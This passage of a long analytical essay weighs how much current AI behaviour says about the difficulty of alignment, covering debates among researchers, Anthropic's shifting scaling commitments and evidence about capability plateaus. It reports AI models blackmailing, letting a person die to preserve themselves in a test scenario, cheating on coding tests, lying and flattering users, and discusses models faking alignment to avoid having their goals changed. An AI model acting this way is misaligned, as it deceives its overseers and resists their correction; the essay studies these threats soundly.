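Barnett and colleagues doubt that there is a sharp line. They expect a long intermediate range, and compare it to genetic engineering for intelligence, which would take many generations to produce people able to defeat everyone else. An AI that could steal a million dollars unnoticed but couldn't defeat an army faces a real temptation, so people can learn something from what it does. How much they learn depends on whether the AI would take a small prize now or wait for a bigger one. Gradual progress therefore weakens the one-try argument but doesn't refute it.

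### Friendly by training

The supplement contains a separate argument, which would hold even if AI systems never planned ahead. Developers train a chatbot on internet text to imitate people, then train it further to be a friendly product. Yudkowsky and Soares say that its insistence that it is friendly is "just not very much evidence about its internal state", because training would have made it say so whether or not it was true. Many different goals could lead an AI to act friendly, and they think most of those goals turn out badly once a powerful AI pursues them hard.

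Carlsmith wrote *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* to address the same worry. The worry is that training leaves the AI with a tangle of strange drives that happen to produce well-rewarded behaviour. The same drives might produce different behaviour in a stronger system, or in situations unlike those in training.

If all this is right, a friendly chatbot is about equally likely whether alignment is easy or hard. The likelihood ratio is close to 1, so seeing the chatbot should hardly change anyone's mind about which is true.

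Barnett and colleagues reply with the example of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. She might be generous or she might be planning to poison everyone, and one could even say that most possible goals that involve sharing cookies aren't generous, but nobody would suspect her without specific evidence. I think the example answers the point about "most possible goals", because training doesn't pick a goal at random from everything possible. It works less well against the rest of the argument, because we trust the coworker partly from knowing a great deal about humans, and partly because nobody selected her from thousands of candidates for how well she shares cookies.

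They also point out that millions of people use AI every day in situations that never appeared in training, often with new tools, and rarely if ever catch a model plotting to kill everyone. This is better evidence than a chatbot's own assurances, because it shows how models behave in situations they weren't trained on. But in all of these situations, as in training, an attempt to kill everyone would have failed. The record is therefore evidence that AI stays friendly when the topics and tools are new, but much weaker evidence that it would stay friendly after a large gain in power.

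Even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that good behaviour is uninformative, that doesn't show the danger is great, because uninformative evidence gives no reason to raise a low estimate. They need separate arguments for their view that an AI's mature preferences are "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours, and some readers who share part of their concern find those arguments incomplete. *If someone builds it, will everyone die*, a review in The Argument that agrees with about half of what they say, says the book proves "a fair bit less than what it states" and relies on two important premises that it barely argues for.

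The case for early preparation requires much less confidence than theirs, though. S.K. notes that it would still be bad to build a superintelligence with a 20% chance of committing genocide and an 80% chance of bringing about utopia.

### A researcher who looks elsewhere

Some people discount present systems for different reasons. In AI Impacts' *Interview on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims*, an anonymous associate professor of computer science, who works on the alignment team of a major AI lab, gives a 25% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 and an 85% chance that it permanently disempowers humanity by then. He agreed when the interviewer, Rose Hadshar, remarked that the details of what AI systems can do now didn't sound very important to his world view.

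He thinks our descendants would become alien to us in the long run even without machine intelligence, and that AI mainly speeds this up. He sees only two stable outcomes. Either competition continues until nothing we would recognise is left, or a totalitarian order locks in its values and gives up much of the ability to grow and change. Humanity would have to steer between them over the next hundred years or so. A chatbot's good behaviour has no bearing on most of this, since the problem would remain even if every AI did what its owner wanted.

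He concedes that the evidence for AI risk is weaker and "easier to spoof" than what people normally demand before adopting expensive policies. He also accepts that someone persuaded by such arguments might have to believe other people with crazy-sounding claims. He trusts his own view anyway because he thinks he has been well calibrated for most of his life, because accomplished people share it, and because the dismissals he hears are poor. The first two reasons are about who believes the claim rather than whether it is true, so an outsider shouldn't give them much weight.

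Present capabilities do matter in one part of his argument. He is 95% confident that AI will get good enough at planning to help push humans to the margins, because more computing power has already solved so many related problems. He expects developers to use a hundred or a thousand times more of it within a few years, which alone would make him 80% confident. So a plateau ought to change when he expects this to happen, even if it didn't change his long-run view.

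### The charge that nothing could count against it

Barnett and colleagues ask that predictions about superintelligence follow from a theory with some evidence behind it. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand a live example of a hostile superintelligence. But if the theory predicts nothing about earlier systems, they call it "functionally unfalsifiable" and think the method is closer to theology than to science. They also complain that Yudkowsky and Soares, who were writing about alignment well before language models, didn't foresee that models as capable as today's would be easy to make friendly, and then said their theories had always been compatible with the result.

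Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, made a similar complaint on LessWrong, in the thread *How do you feel about LessWrong these days*. He thought it was no coincidence that many standard ideas about alignment make no testable predictions until AI has begun to take off. Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, replied that asking him for predictions was a bit like asking for predictions about the cryptocurrency exchange FTX before it collapsed. He expected AI "to look pretty great until it explodes", and called this a core part of the argument that alignment is difficult.

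Turner answered in Bayesian terms that a theory gains on a vaguer one when it gave a higher probability to what happened. If Turner's theory gives an outcome a 90% chance and a vague theory gives it 50%, observing that outcome shifts the odds towards Turner's by a factor of 1.8. Ten such independent observations would shift them by a factor of more than 350. He said that his theory, which he also uses in everyday AI research, makes so many detailed predictions that his estimate of the difficulty of alignment changes from week to week.

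Habryka replied that his model probably makes the same near-term predictions as Turner's, so both deserve equal credit for them. If so, Habryka's theory isn't vague, and Turner's calculation doesn't apply to it. The dispute then depends partly on what people who thought alignment was hard had expected from systems like today's.

### Whether the theories agree about the near term

Turner says that almost nobody predicted that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, would carry out requests involving human values sensibly. Another participant in the thread remembers people in 2019 discussing a robot that could clean a room without breaking vases as if that were a real part of the alignment problem, and expects many of them to say now that it never was.

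Other quotations in the thread support Habryka. An earlier comment warned that methods for keeping today's systems from breaking vases might fail badly for very intelligent ones. *The Value Learning Problem*, a paper from Yudkowsky's institute, says that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended". So the distinction between understanding what people want and caring about it was already in print, and was not invented later to explain away chatbots. But neither quotation is a forecast that good behaviour would come easily. If a pessimist would have given that a 60% chance and an optimist 90%, the pessimist should accept that seeing it lowers the odds that alignment is hard by a third.

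The two sides may differ about the near term more than Habryka allows. On the classic account of misalignment, heavier training on an imperfect measure of success should make a model pursue the measure rather than what its developers intended. Garriga-Alonso says that developers keep increasing this pressure and the models "just get better at following developer intent". If that trend holds, it is a near-term observation on which the theories disagree. A more heavily trained model that cheated more often would be evidence for the pessimists.

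In *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, Thane Ruthenis argues that there is little evidence for the strong claim that superintelligent systems will work like today's language models. Nobody would treat findings about the scripted opponents in a shooting game from around 2000, or about a small network that reads handwritten digits, as facts about a modern language model. Turner puts at least 50% on advanced AI being a natural outgrowth of language models with some extra software around them, and he limits his argument to that case. Suppose someone starts with a 60% chance that ordinary methods fail, whatever form advanced AI takes. If Turner's case has a 50% probability, and the behaviour of current models lowers the chance of failure to 30% in that case but leaves it unchanged otherwise, the overall figure falls to 45%, which is a substantial drop but still leaves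 a large chance of failure. If current models are nearly irrelevant, as Ruthenis argues, then their bad behaviour gives almost no support for pessimism either.

Turner was also frustrated that people so rarely bet on any of this. He had tried to set up a bet with Soares, without success. Good bets are hard to design because nobody can collect after a catastrophe. The usual solution is for the sceptic to pay now and the pessimist to repay later with interest. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion, one sceptic calculated his terms for a stake paid in 2026 and repaid in 2035. He expected shares to grow 7.5% a year and gave himself a 75% chance of being repaid, so he needed 2.56 times his stake back in real terms. If the pessimist could earn the same 7.5%, he would gain from the bet only if he thought there was more than a 25% chance that he would never have to repay. Someone who put the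 chance of disaster by 2035 at 15% would therefore turn it down, just as a sceptic would.

### Arguments that don't wait for data

Another commenter on the essay by Barnett and colleagues replied that many arguments about AI risk are "necessarily logical rather than empirical", because the relevant behaviour won't appear, or will be trivially easy to counter, until systems are very capable. If a person can work out a strategy for a model to deceive its trainers, a future superhuman model might do the same, and the fact that current models can't doesn't refute this.

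That is a good reason to take the possibility seriously, but it doesn't establish how likely that is. Engineers can calculate that a bridge will fail under a load it has never carried, and people believe them because others have measured the strength of steel. An argument about future AI also depends on factual claims about how training shapes goals, and those claims need evidence. Barnett and colleagues are asking for that evidence, which seems fair.

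The same commenter complained that when researchers produce deceptive behaviour in an experiment, critics dismiss it as artificial or as a toy example. Optimists who always dismiss such results are no more open to evidence than the people they criticise. Contrived experiments may be weak evidence of danger, but in that case a model's good behaviour in them is also weak evidence of safety.

### Counting bad behaviour but not good

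The supplement lists six kinds of misbehaviour by AI models. Besides the blackmail and the "MechaHitler" episode, these are several models' choice to let a person die to preserve themselves in a scenario Anthropic constructed, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's regular cheating on coding tasks, an update that made ChatGPT extremely sycophantic, and chatbots that drove users to delusion, psychosis and suicide. Yudkowsky and Soares say these cases "look just like" what their theory of alien drives predicts and contrast sharply with the theory that it is easy to make AI nice.

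This answers the charge that they have no evidence, but it weakens their claim that current behaviour says little. Unless they treat good and bad behaviour alike as signs of guilt, as Spee's judges did, they have to accept that each kind of misbehaviour researchers look for and don't find is at least slight evidence for the optimists.

Good behaviour today may be only weak evidence that alignment is easy. Developers train hard for good behaviour, so misbehaviour that survives the training is more informative, just as an employer learns more from a bad reference than from a glowing one. The phrase "not very much evidence" is compatible with good behaviour counting a little.

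It is less clear that their six cases deserve much weight, because the noise they complain of also affects bad behaviour. A model that has learned to imitate the internet can play a villain as easily as a friend. According to S.K., Grok became MechaHitler after an employee instructed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. ChatGPT's flattery was unintended and broke OpenAI's own rules for its models, but it seems to have come from training that rewarded flattery.

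Cheating has a long history too. A commenter on the Forum quotes a 1998 paper about a program trained to ride a simulated bicycle. The program was rewarded for riding towards a goal but not punished for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Optimists and pessimists would both have expected Claude to find similar loopholes.

S.K.'s best example of something stranger is GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that developed a persona obsessed with spirals and got users to post messages about it on Reddit. S.K. says some Claude models share the interest in spirals. Presumably nobody at OpenAI set out to reward this, so it is decent evidence that training can produce tastes its designers never planned. It is only weak evidence on whether such tastes would be dangerous.

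A list of cases also leaves out how often they occur. Suppose one conversation in ten million goes badly wrong if alignment is easy, and one in a million if it is hard. A billion conversations would then produce about 100 failures in the easy world and 1,000 in the hard one, so a list of six could come from either. We could distinguish the two worlds by their failure rates, or by how those rates change from one model to the next.

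### What would change their minds

Habryka said that if everyone is still alive in 20 or 30 years, that will definitely count against his view, and he would be happy to take it into account then. He didn't think he would have put much probability on disaster by the time he was writing, so survival up to that point was only weak evidence against his view.

The absence of catastrophe is evidence that alignment is easy, but it builds up slowly. Suppose someone thinks alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. They expect no catastrophe if it is easy, and an 80% chance of one within 25 years, spread evenly, if it is hard. Five years without catastrophe would lower their belief that alignment is hard from 50% to about 46%. Twenty-five years would lower it to about 17%, but by then it would be too late to prepare early.

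In *The title is reasonable*, a defender of the book grants that the book and its title may have been a mistake if more optimistic people turn out to be right "about some things", but does not specify any observation to look for. Another participant in the LessWrong thread, who holds a similar theory, admits that its lack of testable predictions "is an issue". He also thinks that demands for immediate bets take unfair advantage of this, because the theory describes a danger that gives no blatant warning.

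S.K. is more specific. To reject the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares, S.K. says, someone would have to show one of three things:

- **Extremely powerful AI is impossible.** S.K. considers this highly unlikely.
- **People can test alignment before the point of no return.** S.K.'s example is a solution to interpretability.
- **Alignment transfers easily** from one system to a more powerful one.

People could see progress on the last two before any AI was able to win a conflict. The book's own argument seems consistent with this, since Yudkowsky and Soares object to current methods partly because nobody understands models well enough to explain why they do one thing rather than another. Habryka's comparison with FTX supports the same point, because outsiders saw a thriving company but anyone with access to the true accounts could have found the shortfall.

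In a useful test, one team might train several models, some with hidden goals. A second team would examine only the models' internal workings, write down how each will act in situations it hasn't met, and then check. If the predictions held up through several generations of increasingly capable models, including cases where a model had something to gain by deceiving people, good behaviour would no longer be the main evidence. A pessimist could still say that everything changes once an AI can win against humans, but would need to explain which part of the tested theory stops working, and why.

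Getting this evidence requires research into how models work, which is itself a form of early preparation. Waiting for chatbots to behave well for longer would not provide it.

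## The case for preparing now and revising as evidence comes in

Some people accept that good behaviour today proves little about much stronger systems, but would still adjust how much work they do as they learn how hard alignment is. They would start now because some of the work is slow. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is an early statement of this position from an AI developer. Anthropic wrote that making advanced AI safe could be anything from very easy to impossible, and described three scenarios.

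| Scenario | How hard safety is | What Anthropic would do |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing training methods are already mostly sufficient, and the main risks are misuse and social disruption | Speed up beneficial uses and help policymakers deal with the disruption |
| Intermediate | Catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it | Identify the dangers, then find and spread safe ways to train powerful systems |
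| Pessimistic | Nobody can control a system much more capable than people | Gather evidence that safety methods fail, and urge the world to stop building such systems |

Anthropic partly agrees with Hanson about why early work is difficult. It says that researchers make little progress without close contact with the thing they study, that the worst problems may appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. Hanson concludes that most of the work should wait for such systems. Anthropic argues that it should build them, which also justifies its business, but admits that this could hasten the danger.

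### Telling the scenarios apart

The plan depends on finding out which scenario is true, and Anthropic warned that the most pessimistic one might look like the optimistic one until very powerful AI exists. A model that passes very hard tests, including tests that tempt it to misbehave, might have good motives or might only be pretending to. Anthropic thought it nearly impossible to tell which without interpretability research, and "merely very difficult" with it. It named the failure of safety techniques as a key sign that the problem has no solution, but added that signs of a pessimistic scenario might be sudden and hard to spot.

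Anthropic said it should act as if it might be in a pessimistic scenario unless it had sufficient evidence that it wasn't. That rule is reasonable when mistakes are irreversible, and it doesn't repeat the error of Spee's judges because it concerns action rather than belief. But Anthropic didn't say how much evidence would be sufficient. It also promised to adjust its use of resources rapidly as it learned more, and without a stated standard, outsiders can't tell whether it has kept that promise.

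Good news doesn't necessarily make early research less valuable. Suppose someone gives the optimistic scenario 30%, the intermediate one 40% and the pessimistic one 30%, and thinks research can avert a catastrophe only in the intermediate case. New evidence then rules out the pessimistic scenario without changing the relative odds of the other two, which rise to 43% and 57%. In the earlier formula, F (the chance that ordinary methods fail) has dropped from 70% to 57%, but S (the share of the harm that early work can avert) has risen from at most four-sevenths to as much as 100%. Research is now worth about 43% more, although the danger is smaller. Good news is a reason to do less research only if it favours the optimistic scenario over the intermediate one.

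### Two readings of the same models

Jan Leike and Evan Hubinger, both of Anthropic, published essays two months apart about how the evidence had changed their minds. Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) is the more hopeful of the two. He had been optimistic since 2022, but he worried about the growth of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks instead of just training it to predict text. On one standard account of misalignment, a model trained this way may become an agent, learn to pursue goals its developers never intended, and deceive anyone who might interfere.

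Early in 2025, the first models with a lot of this training seemed to fit the account. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on coding tests, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and early versions of Claude Opus 4 deceived people at record rates. Leike was nervous enough to write a memo to his colleagues, which he now says "didn't age well". Over the next six months, Anthropic's automated audits rated each new Claude model as better aligned than the last, and models from OpenAI and Google improved too. Fairly simple additions to the training data nearly eliminated one worrying group of behaviours, which includes blackmail. Leike calls the audits very imperfect, and Anthropic was testing its own models. Still, he was right to become more worried when the evidence was bad and less worried when it improved.

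He thinks the problem remains unsolved, because so far people can still read and understand what models produce. Once they can't, developers would be raising a score on a test they can't inspect and don't fully trust. His team spent a good part of 2025 on hard tasks without clear right answers and made little progress.

To get around this, Leike proposes building a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that they trust to do it well, which is easier than aligning a superintelligence. People could check such a model because alignment research is their own field, and it could then work on aligning its more capable successors. Leike thinks such a model is close because Claude already writes almost all of his team's research code. But AI that automates research would also speed up capabilities, which might leave little time to finish the alignment work.

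The help was still modest when he wrote. In an informal poll in late 2025, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. That makes the tools worth about as much as 11–33% more people, which isn't enough to shorten a six-year project to one year. A commenter on the essay raised a different problem. Human scientists catch errors because separate groups make different mistakes, but a field staffed by copies of one model would tend to make the same mistakes everywhere, with nobody independent to notice them.

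Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025) starts from an equally favourable view of current models. He says that choosing between the values Claude 3 Opus would reach on reflection and those a median human would reach would be a close call, and that he would probably choose Claude's. He rates the difficulty of alignment on a scale drawn by his colleague Chris Olah, which runs from trivial, through building the steam engine and the Apollo programme, to solving P versus NP, a famous open problem in mathematics. If developers only have to train away faults they can easily detect, he thinks alignment is at most as hard as building the steam engine and expects them to succeed. He thinks it could still be as hard as the Apollo programme, and that current models have given little evidence against that.

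His reason is that the hard parts of alignment haven't come up yet. The first is overseeing a system smarter than its overseers, who can't reliably check its work. Current models are still below that level. The second is making sure that a model behaves well for the right reasons, so that it also behaves well where nobody can check. Developers have seen only an easy form of this problem, because the misaligned models so far have written out their bad reasoning and misbehaved openly.

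In early 2024, Hubinger had listed three ways in which this second problem might become catastrophic:

- **Training on text alone** might produce a misaligned model. He gave this 5–10%.
- **Reinforcement learning might bring out a bad character** that the model had learned to imitate from text. He gave this 10–15%.
- **Reinforcement learning on long tasks in the real world** might create an agent with its own long-term goals, which would pretend to be aligned so that nobody changed them. He gave this 20–25%.

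By late 2025 he had cut the first to 1–5%, because models trained only to predict text had kept behaving like predictors as they grew. He gave no new figures for the other two. If those stayed the same, and the three possibilities don't overlap, his total fell from 35–50% to 31–45%. The drop is small because the encouraging evidence concerned the threat he had always considered least likely.

He also expects the second threat to get harder to spot. A weak model playing a villain imitates one from fiction, which is probably why it resorts to theatrical acts like blackmail. A stronger model could imitate what it predicts a real misaligned superintelligence would do, and that character would hide its intentions much better.

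Leike and Hubinger disagree most about the third threat. Leike thinks the growth of reinforcement learning in 2025 was a real but unfinished test, and that developers managed the problems it produced. Hubinger thinks the relevant test has barely begun, because developers have done little training on tasks that involve pursuing long-term goals in the world. A model that learns to run a business profitably for months would earn its rewards partly by gathering money and influence, which a coding exercise doesn't require.

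They also differ on how much to leave to automated researchers. Hubinger supports using them, but he wants people to work on the hard parts now. He expects alignment research to still need a lot of human work when the hard parts arrive, and making an automated researcher trustworthy may require solving some of them. People who haven't worked on a problem will also struggle to judge an AI's attempts at it, and a company in a race may not have time to leave everything to the end.

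An experiment could narrow the disagreement between Hubinger and Leike. Hubinger thinks researchers can already study the long-task problem by deliberately creating misaligned models. If several generations of models trained on long business tasks stayed honest, and studies of their internal workings supported that finding, his largest probability should fall substantially. If the models began to fake good behaviour, Leike should be less reassured by what happened in 2025.

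### Commitments that wait for a trigger

Leike and Hubinger mostly discuss how researchers should spend their time. For measures that are expensive or delay a product, people who hold this middle position have a more formal tool, the if-then commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who developed the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer or regulator decides in advance that if a model has a certain dangerous capability, release or further development will wait until certain safeguards are in place.

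In his main example, the trigger is a model that could give a person without expertise a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The developer may then offer the model only in ways that reliably deny such help to determined users, and must store it where terrorists are very unlikely to steal it. A developer that can't do this shouldn't release or even keep the model.

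People who disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive can still agree on an if-then rule, because it keeps spending low if progress stalls and requires safeguards if the dangerous capability appears. Suppose testing costs 1 unit a year and safeguards cost 20 units a year. Ten years of safeguards from the start would cost 200 units. Under the if-then rule, the ten-year total would be 10 units if progress stalled throughout, or 110 if the capability arrived after five years.

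This bargain still requires some spending before the trigger, because the trigger determines when safeguards must work, not when people must start building them. Under the lead-time rule, developers may have to start work on slow safeguards before the first signs of the capability appear. Karnofsky allows for this by asking companies to forecast when the capability will arrive and hire accordingly, and by setting the trigger early enough to leave a buffer. A stall would waste part of this early spending.

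He also thinks the device is poorly suited to harms that build up through many small incidents. He says voluntary promises won't hold for long against large commercial opportunities, so he expected governments to turn the ones that worked into regulation. Until then, companies could include an escape clause that applies if a rival without such commitments is about to overtake them.

Agreeing on responses in advance is a partial answer to the "evidence dilemma" in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the choice between acting early on poor information and waiting too long. In 2024 Transformer described a similar proposal by a group of prominent figures, who wanted a blueprint that matches possible conditions, such as a particular capability or harm, to policy responses. This lets people decide what to do before they have the evidence. But they face the same dilemma again when they have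 to judge whether the evidence is good enough to say that a condition has been met.

Developers can also change their triggers. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on LessWrong, describes conditions that someone might have written in 2020, such as an AI that appears deceptive or pretends to be aligned. Models have since met or nearly met them, and the post concludes that developers should pause. One could reply that people in 2020 didn't know which signs mattered and were right to revise their triggers as they learned. But a trigger doesn't really commit a company to anything if the company can revise it whenever it becomes inconvenient.

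### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Anthropic was the first company to publish commitments of this kind, in September 2023. Its Responsible Scaling Policy matched levels of capability to required safeguards, and the company said it would pause if the safeguards weren't ready in time. Anthropic replaced that policy with version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) on 24 February 2026 and had issued four more revisions by July. In version 3.0, Anthropic promises to delay development only if it has a very capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures that Anthropic doesn't yet match. The most demanding safeguards became recommendations for the whole industry.

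Anthropic (2026) said it loosened its promise because it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate was against regulation, and no company could meet some of the later requirements alone. For example, the research organisation RAND says that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic did not cite reassuring evidence about alignment. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says in his own account, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of crossing the next thresholds within two years. So the company loosened its promise as the more demanding requirements came closer, not because the danger had receded.

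Thresholds have been hard to apply in practice. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stricter protections against weapons misuse because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. Nine months later, after supporting a large laboratory trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

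Karnofsky describes another unforeseen effect of if-then commitments. If Anthropic had declared that a model crossed one of the next thresholds, its own rules would have required a pause that could badly damage the company, with little visible public benefit. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models fell short, although he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. When the required response would hurt a company, the commitment can therefore distort its judgement of whether a threshold has been crossed, and outsiders should give less weight to its reassurances. Karnofsky has a stake in the matter, since he works for Anthropic and is married to its president.

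People outside the company disagreed about the change. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, wrote that they first reacted rather negatively, especially to the loss of the pause commitment. They came to prefer that a company be honest about what it will do than make a promise it would not have kept, and they note that Anthropic hasn't lowered any safeguard already in place. They worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast. Karnofsky replied that his writing on these commitments had always presented them as a route to government policy and had generally mentioned escape clauses.

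In a reaction that appears in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, another LessWrong post, Yudkowsky said he had never had any confidence in the policy and asked people not to be surprised in the same direction every time. His request again applies the law of conserved expected evidence, and it is a fair one to make of anyone whose trust in company promises keeps falling. A reader who was willing to give him credit asked where he had called the policy empty in advance.

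The change affects the bargain behind if-then commitments. Sceptics lose nothing, because the commitments still impose little burden if AI progress stalls. Worried people agreed to wait for the trigger because they expected strong safeguards to follow, and they now have more reason to want some of those safeguards in law beforehand. Williams and Freund similarly conclude that if Anthropic can't act alone, it should push harder for regulation.

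### Cases of scaling back

In at least one case, Anthropic has relaxed a requirement because it judged a danger to be smaller. The first version of its policy required stricter safeguards if a model could copy itself and survive without human help. In October 2024 Anthropic decided that this ability, at the level it had originally specified, didn't require stricter safeguards, and it turned the threshold into a checkpoint that prompts more testing and faster preparation. Version 3.0 of the policy also drops radiological and nuclear risks from the list of catastrophic dangers without explanation. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may now think these risks are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

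Anthropic can't relax its current protections against chemical and biological weapons in the same way, because it promises to keep them at least as strong. That can be sensible if the burden is small, and Anthropic says the burden of introducing them was reasonable. But Karnofsky is unsure that blocking misuse on these particular topics was worth all the effort.

Under Version 3.0, favorable evidence counts for more when the danger comes from the model itself. For systems that could sabotage an AI company's work, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that this won't happen, instead of following a fixed list of controls. Evidence that a model has no inclination to deceive can be part of that argument. If such evidence became reliable, developers could meet the recommendation with less monitoring and fewer restrictions.

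Garriga-Alonso has gone furthest, giving up his safety job. Dalrymple has cut his estimate of extinction risk. He is optimistic about using AI to help oversee stronger AI, partly because he finds current models better aligned than he had expected, Transformer reports. Leike and Hubinger also became less worried about particular threats, but neither recommends less work. By the earlier arithmetic, their position is consistent if what they have learned is mostly evidence against the pessimistic scenario.

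Published figures for staff and spending would make it easier to see whether an organisation adjusts its effort to the evidence. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could commit to a minimum level of staff or spending for its safety goals. A company could also write if-then commitments to relax precautions when the evidence points to lower risk. In 2025, for instance, Anthropic could have promised to relax its weapons safeguards if the laboratory trial showed that its models gave novices no real help, and to restore them when a more capable model arrived.

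## What a stall in AI capabilities would show

Karnofsky's if-then commitments impose little burden if AI progress stalls, so sceptics can accept them. But someone has to be able to tell whether progress has stalled. Commentators have announced a plateau at least twice since ChatGPT appeared, and each time the best models kept improving at the same pace or faster. The next announcement could still be right, so it helps to decide now what evidence would show a stall.

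### What would count as a plateau

A plateau is a lasting stall in capability gains despite continued investment. Anyone who claims to see one should be able to say which measure has stalled, for how long, and how much developers spent during that time.

A reasonable way to measure a stall is the Capabilities Index of Epoch AI, a research organisation, which combines models' results on many tests into one score. The record score rose from 144.6 at the end of March 2025 to 158.6 in early March 2026, or about 15 points a year. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam gives the rule of thumb that a rise of about five points has accompanied each doubling of the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate (here 80%). At 15 points a year, the time horizon grows about eightfold annually,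 so a year without growth would be easy to notice.

A few months of flat scores would show much less. Epoch's margin of error for GPT-5.2 Pro runs from 153.0 to 157.2, a range wider than three months of normal progress. Tests also run out of hard questions, and scores then level off even if the models keep improving. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

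The result also depends on which curves are fitted to the data. When Epoch AI tested whether progress had accelerated, its candidates included a straight line, a straight line that may bend once, and several curves that can only bend upwards. These suit a test for acceleration, but a test for a plateau would also need curves that level off. Those curves should be chosen before anyone sees the data, because people who choose afterwards can usually find one that supports the conclusion they prefer.

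A stall in capabilities would be weak evidence about the limits of the technology if developers had cut their investment. *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business daily Világgazdaság, reports that Anthropic has put off training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, to January 2027. It also relays a report that OpenAI may burn through $45 billion of cash in 2026, about 80% more than earlier forecasts. If lenders withdrew funding, progress might stop for lack of money, and it could resume when funding returned.

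A checkable definition of a stall might require that the best score on a broad index of AI capabilities rise at less than a quarter of its earlier rate, while higher scores are still possible, developers spend at least as much on training as before, and no leading developer has paused. The one-quarter threshold is arbitrary, but the definition needs some threshold. It also needs a minimum duration, which depends on how often earlier slowdowns turned out to be temporary.

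### Pretraining can stall on its own

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. In post-training, developers teach it to answer questions and solve problems, partly by rewarding correct solutions. According to *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026), pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness, the software around the model, lets it apply the knowledge to a task.

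The usual measure of pretraining is log-perplexity, the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Lower scores are better. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, disclosed the scores of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model that began to produce major results in mathematics about 0.76. The typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the right next token therefore rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

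Most of the second rise came very late. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and from models that reason at length before they answer. The larger GPT-4.5 was the exception. Yet Epoch AI finds that growth in its index sped up by 90% in April 2024, in the middle of the flat stretch. Someone who watched only pretraining would have seen a plateau while overall progress was speeding up.

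Pachocki says reasoning adds a great deal of capability without lowering perplexity at all, and he accepts that the measure misses this progress. He also says that no model can predict text perfectly, because some of it is unpredictable, and nobody knows how much. As models approach that limit, perplexity will fall more and more slowly, but he expects each small fall to bring a larger gain in intelligence. If he is right, perplexity could level off just when models are improving fastest.

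### The claims of 2024 and 2025

In November 2024, several news outlets reported that OpenAI and its rivals were getting disappointing returns from larger pretraining runs. Judging by OpenAI's figures, the reports were largely right about pretraining at that company. In a LessWrong comment, gw (2026) calls it common knowledge that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years. AI progress as a whole was not slowing, though many people took the news to mean that it was. Developers had found something else to scale. Besides the speed-up in its own index, Epoch dates a 40% acceleration in METR's time-horizon trend to October 2024, the month before the stories appeared.

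The second claim followed the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, which many commentators saw as too small a step. In a discussion that the LessWrong user tdko started, one participant judged that the faster growth in time horizons that some people expected "did not hold up", but admitted that a single data point might soon prove them wrong. Another replied that the comparison mixed Anthropic's models with OpenAI's. Among OpenAI's models, the horizon rose from 92 minutes for o3 in April to 137 minutes for GPT-5, which implies a doubling every six and a half months. The replier added that GPT-5 could have reached 161 minutes without some spurious failures, so grading a handful of tasks differently would shorten the doubling time to four and a half months.

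Epoch's index does show a slowdown around this time. From o3 in April 2025 to GPT-5 Pro in October, the record rose only 3.2 points, a rate of about 7 a year. Over the next five months it rose 8.3, a rate of about 20 a year. But the slowdown depends partly on the starting date. From o3-pro in June to GPT-5 in August, the rate was close to 16 a year, which is normal. Epoch's September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra lists a score of 167 for the model, compared with 150 for GPT-5 thirteen months earlier. People who expected a plateau after GPT-5 were extrapolating from a few slow months.

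Both episodes should have changed sceptics' views. Suppose that in November 2024 someone thought there was a 30% chance that a lasting plateau had just begun. They might have given the index a 5% chance of keeping its pace for the next two years if a plateau had begun, and an 80% chance if it hadn't. The index did keep its pace, so they should now think there is a little under a 3% chance that a plateau began then. They may still expect one to begin later, though on less evidence than they thought they had.

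### Readings from late 2026

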